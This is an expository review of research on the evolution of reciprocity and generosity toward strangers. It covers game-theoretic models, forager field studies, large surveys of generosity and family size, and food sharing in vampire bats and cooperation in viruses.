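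Fehr and Henrich reply that people can tell one-shot encounters from repeated ones. In public goods games where players could punish one another, people contributed 95 per cent of their money when the group stayed together and 60 to 70 per cent when players met only once. In ultimatum games, 82 per cent of responders demanded more as soon as later proposers could see which offers they had rejected.

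Responders also adjust to how much a rejection can achieve, which they would not do if they rejected offers out of blind anger. A single responder rejects an offer of 20 per cent with a probability of about 0.8. When five responders receive the same offer and any of them can accept it, the probability falls to about 0.15, because one person can no longer punish the proposer alone. Responders who believed that all the others would reject the offer were as likely to reject it as a single responder.

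These results refute the idea that people treat every encounter as part of a long relationship, but not the weaker idea that they adjust too little to one-off encounters. People contributed 60 to 70 per cent to others they would never meet again, which is less than 95 per cent but still a large sacrifice. A habit that people only partly correct would produce the same pattern.

Fehr and Henrich also doubt that early humans rarely met strangers. They cite recent foragers, such as the !Kung of the Kalahari. They estimate that an average person looking for a mate there covers an area with about 1,500 inhabitants, too many to form lasting relationships with all of them. In severe droughts, groups that hardly knew each other gathered at the few remaining water holes. In Australia, travellers performed rituals to enter another group's camp, and people usually killed travellers who didn't.

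If some encounters were worth cooperating in and others weren't, selection should have favoured people who could tell them apart. Fehr and Henrich give an example in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting again is above 0.7. Someone who knows to defect at 0.5 should find it even easier to defect when the chance is zero.

They raise two more problems for the mismatch hypothesis. Other primates also live in small groups and meet repeatedly, but they don't behave like strong reciprocators, even in zoos where their groups are unnaturally large. And many human participants are completely selfish, although the supposed habit should affect everyone. The first point shows that repeated encounters alone aren't enough to produce such a habit, but reciprocity may still have helped produce the human one. The second is weaker, because people differ in most evolved traits and in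 what they have learned about strangers.

### Why it can pay to treat a stranger as a future partner

The example of someone who defects when there is no chance of meeting again assumes that people can know there is no chance. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that nobody could know this in ancestral conditions. Two people might meet again as long as both are alive, so a person can only estimate the chance from clues such as the stranger's accent or the distance from home.

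Suppose that cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3, and that the partner plays tit-for-tat. The encounter may be the only one, or the first of ten on average:

| | They never meet again | They meet ten times on average |
|---|---|---|
| **Play tit-for-tat** | 2 | 20 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 3 |

A person loses 1 by treating a one-shot encounter as repeated and 17 by treating a repeated encounter as one-shot. Cooperating is therefore better on average if the chance of meeting again is above one in 18, or about 5.6 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure the encounter is one-shot still gains 0.8 on average by cooperating (0.1 × 17 − 0.9 × 1). If only half of strangers are willing to cooperate, the chance of meeting again has to be above one in nine.

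Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 individuals over 10,000 generations. Half of the encounters were one-shot, and each individual saw an imperfect clue about whether its encounter was one-shot or repeated. Individuals calculated the probabilities correctly and believed an encounter was one-shot when that was more likely than not. In the first generation, they almost never cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-shot, but their willingness to do so could evolve.

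| Chance that a "one-shot" belief is wrong | Average length of repeated encounters | Cooperation despite a one-shot belief |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

In the last row, the chance of being wrong is only just above the break-even figure of 5.6 per cent, so cooperating brought little advantage. In a second set of simulations, individuals always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before believing an encounter was one-shot could evolve. In a typical case, they evolved to cooperate in about 60 per cent of one-shot encounters and defect in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

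These individuals can tell one-shot encounters from repeated ones and still cooperate in most of the one-shot ones. The model therefore explains how people could believe an experimenter who says they will never meet their partners again, behave differently when they will, and still give. It doesn't make cooperation worthwhile for someone who is certain that an encounter is one-shot. Applying the model to the laboratory also requires assuming that people respond, out of evolved habit, to the experimenter's promise as they would to any other clue that could be wrong.

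The result also depends on how valuable relationships were. If repeated encounters lasted two rounds on average and the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, defecting would yield more even when the partner was a reciprocator and the encounter was certain to be the repeated kind. Fehr and Henrich stress that in a famine, when a single defection could save a life, the chance of meeting again would have to be close to 1 for cooperating to be the better choice.

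### What happens when hesitant players can make amends

In the simulations, any player who defected in the first round had to keep defecting. McNally and Tanner (2011) objected that a hesitant player could defect once, then cooperate if the partner came back. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accepted that this might make first-round cooperation less valuable, but still expected selection to favour cooperating in the first round. They added that people do give on the first move, so a strategy of defecting first can't describe them.

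Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, tested the objection by rerunning the model with other strategies. When simple hesitant players replaced permanent defectors, one-shot cooperation became less common but often survived, much as Delton and colleagues expected. Zefferman then introduced a shrewder hesitant player, who defects in the first round, cooperates in the second and continues until the partner defects. He also switched a few tit-for-tat players to the more forgiving tit-for-two-tats. With these changes, one-shot cooperation almost disappeared in all 750 combinations of benefits, relationship lengths and clues.

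The payoffs from a repeated encounter show why. With the same benefit, cost and average of ten rounds as before, the player in each row expects:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against tit-for-two-tats | Against a hesitant player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 20 | 0.9 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| **Hesitant player** | 4.5 | 21 | 18 |

A tit-for-tat player punishes the opening defection, and the relationship soon breaks down. A tit-for-two-tats player overlooks it and earns far more, so forgiveness spreads, as it can when some players use suspicious tit-for-tat. Once most people are forgiving, a hesitant player earns 21 instead of 20, because defecting in the first round saves one gift and goes unpunished. Hesitant players save the same amount in one-shot encounters, and they take over. Partners in lasting relationships still cooperate from the second round onwards,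 but people no longer give to new acquaintances.

Zefferman also analysed the extreme case in which players cannot tell whether an encounter is one-shot. Cooperating with strangers is stable in roughly 85 per cent of the combinations if the only alternative is permanent defection, in 64 per cent against the simple hesitant player, and in none against shrewd hesitant players and tit-for-two-tats together.

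Delton and colleagues have shown that reciprocity alone can produce one-shot generosity, so such generosity does not have to come from something else, but Zefferman has shown that reciprocity does not always produce it. Both chose which strategies to include in their models, and nobody knows which ones were available to early humans.

### Norms and competition between groups

Zefferman concludes that different groups would settle into different customs, and that individuals would do best by learning their own group's customs. Under this "norm psychology" hypothesis, participants bring the rules they grew up with into the laboratory.

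Competition between groups could then favour cooperative customs. Suppose that half of all encounters are one-shot, that the rest have a 50 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and that a gift costs the giver 1 and is worth 8 to the recipient. Cooperating at once can be a stable custom, and so can defecting first and then making amends, because in either case nobody gains by changing alone. People earn an average of 10.5 per encounter in a group where everyone cooperates at once, and 3.5 in a group where everyone defects first. If richer groups displace poorer ones, the more generous custom spreads.

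Boyd, Gintis, Bowles, Henrich and others have used cultural group selection to explain strong reciprocity. According to Price, they argue that groups with more strong reciprocators win more wars, share risks better and manage common resources more successfully. They rely mainly on culture because migration makes groups genetically similar, while migrants may adopt the customs of the group they join.

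Across the 15 small-scale societies, how much people traded in markets and how much their livelihoods depended on cooperating with non-relatives together explained 47 per cent of the variation in average ultimatum offers. This suggests that people bring local habits to the game. It doesn't show that competition between groups produced those habits, because individuals could also learn them by noticing which behaviour benefits them where they live.

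Raihani and Bshary report further objections. Later studies found that cooperation can vary as much between communities of the same culture as between cultures, which leaves less for cultural differences to explain. Models give conflicting results on whether a tendency to copy the majority helps costly cooperation spread. Cultural group selection also predicts that people will help members of their own group and possibly harm outsiders, but an anonymous participant in a laboratory has no obvious reason to assume that the other players belong to the same group.

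Even if competition between groups produced the tendency, the tendency might not be biologically altruistic, because such competition makes a group's members depend on one another. Researchers would still have to show that generous members left fewer descendants than they would have by being selfish.

Price thinks it is too early to invoke group selection before researchers have exhausted explanations based on advantages to individuals. Besides mismatch and uncertainty, Raihani and Bshary suggest that helping strangers may be a way to find good partners. They also point out that in everyday life people can often divide a favour into small parts and stop if the other person doesn't respond. This turns a single meeting between strangers into a repeated game, in which people who habitually start generously would lose little.

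### Narrow and wide readings of the experiments

Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, distinguishes two ways to interpret experiments in which people pay to punish others. The narrow reading is that the experiments measure what people tend to do under controlled conditions, and the wide reading is that they also show how people sustain cooperation outside the laboratory. Guala accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments. But he finds that the wide reading is not supported by ethnographic studies of societies where individuals punish one another without a central authority, or by the history of communities that manage shared resources.

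Even read narrowly, one-shot money games show that many people will pay to reward or punish a stranger, and that how much they do so depends on the price. Fehr and Henrich describe an experiment that made rewarding and punishing five times as expensive. Participants immediately did less of both, and their partners, expecting this, cooperated less. These results hold even if losing money doesn't reduce fitness, and even if the tendency to reward and punish strangers is left over from repeated interactions. Conclusions from public goods games have to be more cautious, because an unknown share of contributions are mistakes.

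On the wide reading, the experiments support the claim that laboratory behaviour reflects something about life outside, since offers vary with how people in different societies make a living. They don't establish that people outside the laboratory cooperate because strangers punish one another at their own expense, and Guala's evidence counts against this, at least for the small societies and shared resources he considers.

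The evolutionary argument requires the broadest interpretation of these results, because it uses a loss of euros as evidence of how many descendants generous people left in past societies. A one-shot game can show that someone chose to help when the rules ruled out repayment, but not whether the habit behind that choice left people with fewer descendants or brought them partners. Reciprocity and group competition therefore both remain possible explanations.

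## Studies that measure survival and reproduction

Some researchers have tested directly whether helpful individuals leave more descendants, by counting people's children or recording who feeds whom. Others have studied animals and viruses. If reciprocity works, helping others brings help in return, and that help raises the helper's chances of surviving and reproducing by more than helping lowered them. Most of the studies test only one of these two steps. The human studies are also correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be generous throughout their lives, so something else may explain why helpful or popular people have larger families.

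### Popular people in forager camps

The Agta of the northern Philippines live in camps of about 50 people and get their food by fishing, hunting, gathering and trading with farmers. For *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (2017), Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues asked 297 adults in 18 camps to name the best storytellers in their camp. Of the 324 people they scored, the 125 with more nominations than their camp's average counted as skilled. Skilled storytellers had 0.53 more living children than the others, after allowing for age, sex and camp (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.96).

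When 291 adults named up to five people they would most like to live with, skilled storytellers had almost twice the odds of being chosen. Being the chooser's parent, child or sibling made about as much difference, and a reputation for fishing made less. In a separate game, people privately divided tokens, each worth about one meal of rice, between themselves and camp-mates shown in photographs. Skilled storytellers were more likely to receive rice, much as people with generous reputations received more in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*.

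Agta stories often praise sharing and equality, and people in camps with more storytellers gave away more rice. If the stories make a camp more cooperative, telling them helps everyone, and the rice and company that storytellers receive are the return. But listeners may simply have been rewarding entertainment, which would be direct exchange and would not require a reputation.

Causation could also run the other way. Elders tell these stories to children, so parents with more living children get more practice and may become known as good storytellers. The size of the effect is also uncertain. With this sample, an estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.43 children, so a significant result will exaggerate the true difference if that difference is smaller. Smith and colleagues call their findings largely correlational.

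Among the BaYaka, foragers in the Congo Basin, some men marry more than one woman at a time. Chaudhary, Salali and colleagues (2015), in *Polygyny without wealth*, compared ten such men with 29 others and found that the polygynous men had 1.3 more living children on average, after adjusting for age (p = 0.025). Because the sample was so small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.4 children.

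To measure popularity, the researchers asked every adult in three camps to give three honey sticks to anyone else in the camp. Men who had had several wives at once received more sticks, although there were only five such men in these camps. These five were not significantly taller or stronger than the other men. In one camp, a man with several wives received 17 sticks, while the average man received 4.5.

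That man was his camp's spokesman, as was the most popular man in another camp. Spokesmen direct the sharing of gifts from outsiders and often get a larger share. Their position could therefore explain both their popularity and their marriages, whether or not they had been generous.

*Competition for Cooperation* (Chaudhary, Salali and colleagues, 2016), a second analysis of the honey game, covered 97 adults. It found that people who received more sticks also got food from more camp members in everyday life and weighed more for their height. Women who received more sticks had more children for their age. The regression coefficient was 0.19 (p = 0.010, 49 women), with a plausible range of roughly 0.05 to 0.33.

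The gifts were measured at one moment, whereas the number of children reflects a woman's whole reproductive life so far. People might also have given honey to mothers with many children to feed. Chaudhary and colleagues found no significant correlation between gifts and the number of dependent children at home, but a sample of 51 women is too small to rule out a modest one.

The honey game has a bigger limitation as a test of reciprocity. It recorded what people received but not what they had done to earn it, and it couldn't show who was generous because nobody could keep a stick. Some people may have inherited their friends, since the number of sticks men and women received was correlated with the number their fathers received, though the researchers had only 14 father-child pairs. The BaYaka results therefore support the idea that help from others improves nutrition and fertility, but not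 the idea that people get this help by helping.

*Dyadic inter-group cooperation in shotgun hunting activities in a Congo Basin village* (2024), a study from the same region, reports that BaYaka hunters with more living children were more likely to join hunts that their Yambe neighbours organised, even after allowing for age. Having a large family may be a reason to cooperate rather than a result of it.

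### Generosity and family size in large surveys

In *Generosity pays*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2018) used four surveys from richer countries, with nearly 60,000 participants in all. They classed people as less selfish for things like giving to charity, volunteering or offering their seat on public transport. Less selfish people tended to have more children and higher incomes.

Two of the surveys followed the same people over time, which is better evidence than surveying them once. According to Pacific Standard's *Altruists Make More Money and Have More Kids*, the British survey compared people's giving and volunteering in 2010 with their families and incomes in 2016. Between those years, the more generous people had more children and larger gains in income. In the American survey, which ran for 14 years, the most generous quarter had the most children and the highest incomes.

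In the other two surveys, the least selfish people had the most children, but moderately unselfish people had the highest incomes. A researcher who used income as a stand-in for reproductive success would have wrongly concluded that moderately unselfish people had the most children.

The main confound is that people can choose how many children to have. Selfish people may want fewer because raising children takes time and money, and they may have worse relationships, which give them fewer chances to have children. Neither explanation requires anyone to repay a generous person's help. In *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money* (Dolan, 2018), Eriksson says he suspects that unselfish people build stronger relationships, but that the data couldn't test this.

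Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, repeated part of the analysis with 2,367 people from a representative Dutch panel. They measured self-interest with three statements about helping others, which Eriksson and colleagues had also used, and with a task in which people made six choices about dividing resources between themselves and another person.

People who scored as more self-interested on the three statements had slightly fewer children. The correlation was −0.08, or −0.04 after allowing for age and gender. The smaller figure means that someone one standard deviation more self-interested than average would have about 0.05 fewer children. Choices in the division task, which is much closer to what people do in laboratory games, were unrelated to the number of children. Neither measure was associated with higher personal income, and the three statements were also unrelated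 to household income, contrary to the earlier finding.

Hoyer and colleagues separately measured greed as a constant desire for more. Greedier people had slightly higher household incomes but fewer children. Age explains part of the link with fewer children, because younger people were greedier and had had less time to start a family.

The pattern may also differ between men and women. *The Association between Pro-Social Attitude and Reproductive Success* reports that, in a sample of American high-school graduates, men who volunteered had more children than men who didn't, but women who volunteered had fewer than women who didn't. Women without children may have had more time to volunteer. Higher income went with fewer children in this sample, so here too money would have been a misleading measure of reproduction.

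### Food sharing in camps that stay together

The theory of direct reciprocity predicts that people reciprocate more when they are more likely to meet again, which is more specific than predicting that generous people do well. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) tested this among the Agta in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, with food as the outcome.

The researchers visited camps repeatedly and scored how far the membership had changed, from 0 if everyone had left to 1 if nobody had. This score stands in for the continuation probability in the models, although it measures the stability of the whole camp, not the chance that two particular people will meet again. In six camps, they also asked households each evening who had given them food and whom they had given food to. From 103 days of answers, they calculated how closely the food each household gave another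 matched the food it got back.

| Camp stability | Number of families | Correlation between giving and receiving | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 14 | 0.95 | yes |
| 0.61 | 23 | 0.98 | yes |
| 0.51 | 10 | 0.38 | no |
| 0.38 | 13 | 0.80 | yes |
| 0.21 | 6 | 0.52 | no |
| 0.12 | 9 | 0.53 | no |

The two most stable camps reciprocated most and the two least stable reciprocated weakly, but of the two in the middle, the less stable camp reciprocated more. The three camps with significant reciprocity were also the three largest, so data from these six camps can't separate the effect of stability from that of size.

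A statistical model of the rice game, based on the 11 camps with a stability score, predicted that people in a camp with no turnover (a score of 1) would give away 68 percentage points more of their rice than people in a camp that changed completely (a score of 0). The camps' actual scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.79, and over that range the predicted difference is about 45 points. Camp size had no significant effect on giving in the game.

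The odds of a player giving rice to someone were about 50 per cent higher if that person also gave rice to the player. Everyone decided in private, so players couldn't have been responding to each other's choices. The mutual giving probably reflects friendships that existed before the game.

In a second game, people could take rice from others. Those in unstable camps took more, mainly from camp-mates who had started with more rice, whether or not those camp-mates had taken from them. Smith and colleagues interpret this as demand sharing, a custom in which people ask for or take a share of what others have and the owners don't resist, so food can circulate in a camp without reciprocity. They cite a similar contrast among the Ache of South America, who shared meat widely when they moved through the forest and more reciprocally after they settled on reservations.

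The main confound is distance to town. Stable camps were closer to town (a correlation of −0.77), and distance predicted giving in the rice game just as well as stability did. People near towns have more access to schools, churches, health care and paid work. Smith and colleagues argue that this access makes people settle down, which leads to reciprocity. They found no effect of paid work on giving, but with 11 camps they couldn't test every other way a town might change how people share.

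In the game, each additional dependent child raised the share of rice a person kept by 1.8 percentage points. A parent with five children to feed would therefore look more selfish than a childless neighbour who cared just as much about others.

### Vampire bats

Common vampire bats drink only blood. They must eat at least every other day, according to a zoo's account in *Welfare and Enrichment of Managed Nocturnal Species, Supported by Technology*. A bat that finds nothing one night therefore has about one more night to find a meal before its life is in danger. Other bats in the roost can regurgitate blood for it. A small donation probably does a well-fed bat little harm and may save a hungry one, so b is likely far larger than c.

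Wilkinson's *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* found that sharing among wild bats depended equally and independently on how closely two bats were related and how much opportunity they had to reciprocate. A later study of captive bats, Carter and Wilkinson's *Food sharing in vampire bats* (2013), pointed more strongly to reciprocity. The help a bat had received predicted its donations better than relatedness or harassment did. Of the pairs that shared food, 64 per cent were unrelated, close to the 67 per cent expected if the bats ignored kinship.

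Bats that spend a lot of time together could give each other similar amounts of food without keeping track of anything. Carter and Wilkinson conclude in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* that firm proof of reciprocity requires testing how bats respond when a partner stops returning help.

In *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015), Carter and Wilkinson withheld food from each of 14 adult females six times and recorded which of 28 possible donors fed her. For part of the experiment, they kept some of a female's past donors from helping her, for example by making them go hungry at the same time.

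The hungry females received less food when a past donor was unavailable than when another bat was unavailable, so donors were not interchangeable. Females that had fed more unrelated bats in earlier years had more donors and received more food when their usual donors couldn't help. This is good evidence that helping unrelated bats goes with getting more help in an emergency. But the researchers did not control which bats had been helpful, so sociable bats may simply have both given and received more. The donors' responses also became more varied once their partners couldn't reciprocate, so it is unclear whether bats withhold food from partners who don't repay them.

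Vampire bats that don't know each other build up to sharing food gradually. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) put unrelated females together and found that they groomed each other increasingly often before the first food donation. Grooming takes little effort, so a bat loses little if the other doesn't respond. New food-sharing relationships were rare, but those that formed were reciprocal.

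A follow-up, *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats* (2024), scored the first six hours that 35 newly introduced pairs of bats spent together. These first encounters did not strongly predict which pairs would later cooperate. This result fits a gradual build-up of trust better than a decision based on first impressions.

*Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* suggests, as an alternative to reciprocity, that bonded females may be interdependent, because they share food inside the roost and compete with unfamiliar bats for wounds on prey outside it. With interdependence s, a donation that gives the recipient b and takes c from the donor benefits the donor without any return if sb > c. If the blood is worth ten times as much to the recipient as to the donor, s needs to be only slightly above 0.1. Repeated sharing could also create the interdependence, since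 a bat that relies on a partner's donations loses them when that partner dies. Reciprocity and interdependence would then be hard to tell apart even with complete records of who survived.

### Food as a stand-in for fitness

None of the bat experiments counted deaths or offspring. The researchers fed the hungry bat after each hour of observation, so its life was not at risk if other bats refused to feed it. Food is still a proxy for fitness, though a closer one than money, because an animal must eat to survive.

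The timing of a meal matters too. In a 2002 study by David Stephens and colleagues, blue jays kept cooperating only when they had to wait for their food and when their partner reciprocated. A payoff table in grams of food would not show the wait.

Bshary and Raihani describe how reputation works in the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. Cleaners prefer the clients' protective mucus, and biting it counts as cheating. Clients that can reach several cleaners leave after a bite and visit a different one next time, while those with only one cleaner nearby chase it. Clients also watch how a cleaner treats the fish ahead of them, and invite it to clean them only if it behaves well. Cleaners cheat less when other fish are watching.

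When a client fish avoids a cleaner that cheats, this is partner choice rather than indirect reciprocity, because the client gives nothing up and gets better service elsewhere. Cleaners earn food for behaving well, but the evidence concerns their behaviour, not how many offspring they have.

Reviewers disagree about how common reciprocity is among animals, partly because they define it differently. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* cites evidence of various reciprocal exchanges in over 160 species, including species whose members may follow a rule as loose as "help anyone if helped by someone". *Game theory in biology* uses a strict definition and cites a review that found that firm evidence is rare.

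Pied flycatchers join their neighbours in mobbing predators, harassing them until they leave, and field experiments support reciprocity between neighbours. But mobbing also drives the predator away from the helper's own nest. Birds of other species join in too, and if they were exchanging favours, they would need a surprisingly sophisticated way to keep track of who had helped whom.

### Payoffs measured as growth

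Microbes reproduce so quickly that researchers can measure fitness directly. Paul Turner and Lin Chao did this in 1999 with φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several viruses infect the same cell, they share the products they need to reproduce. A virus cooperates by making these products and defects by taking more than its share.

Turner and Chao let the virus evolve for many generations under conditions where several viruses usually infected each cell. They then measured how fast the evolved virus and its ancestor multiplied when each was rare or common. These are the fitness values relative to the ancestor growing alone:

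| | Among ancestors | Among evolved viruses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ancestor (cooperates)** | 1.00 (R) | 0.65 (S) |
| **Evolved virus (defects)** | 1.99 (T) | 0.83 (P) |

The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, so the viruses were in a prisoner's dilemma. A population of only defectors is 17 per cent less fit than the ancestors. The payoffs in the table measure reproduction, so nobody has to assume how money or food affects it. The experiment confirms that selection can produce mutual defection even though all the players would do better if they all cooperated.

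Yeast cells use an enzyme to break down table sugar outside the cell, and most of the resulting glucose diffuses to their neighbours. Jeff Gore and colleagues found in 2009 that cells that don't make the enzyme can spread while they are rare, but then coexist with those that do, as in a snowdrift game. Bshary and Raihani think this is common in microbes, because making more of a shared substance usually brings diminishing benefits. They suspect that many human public goods also work this way, although in most laboratory games each contribution adds the same amount.

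These experiments test the payoffs of a single round and how selection acts on them, but they can't test reciprocity. A φ6 virus can't recognise the virus it shares a cell with, remember what that virus did or refuse to help it next time. For players that could, the payoffs in the table would put the grim-trigger threshold at about 0.85. φ6 can still escape the dilemma when usually only one virus infects each cell, because it then shares its products mainly with its own descendants. Fitness did not decline in populations kept under these conditions.
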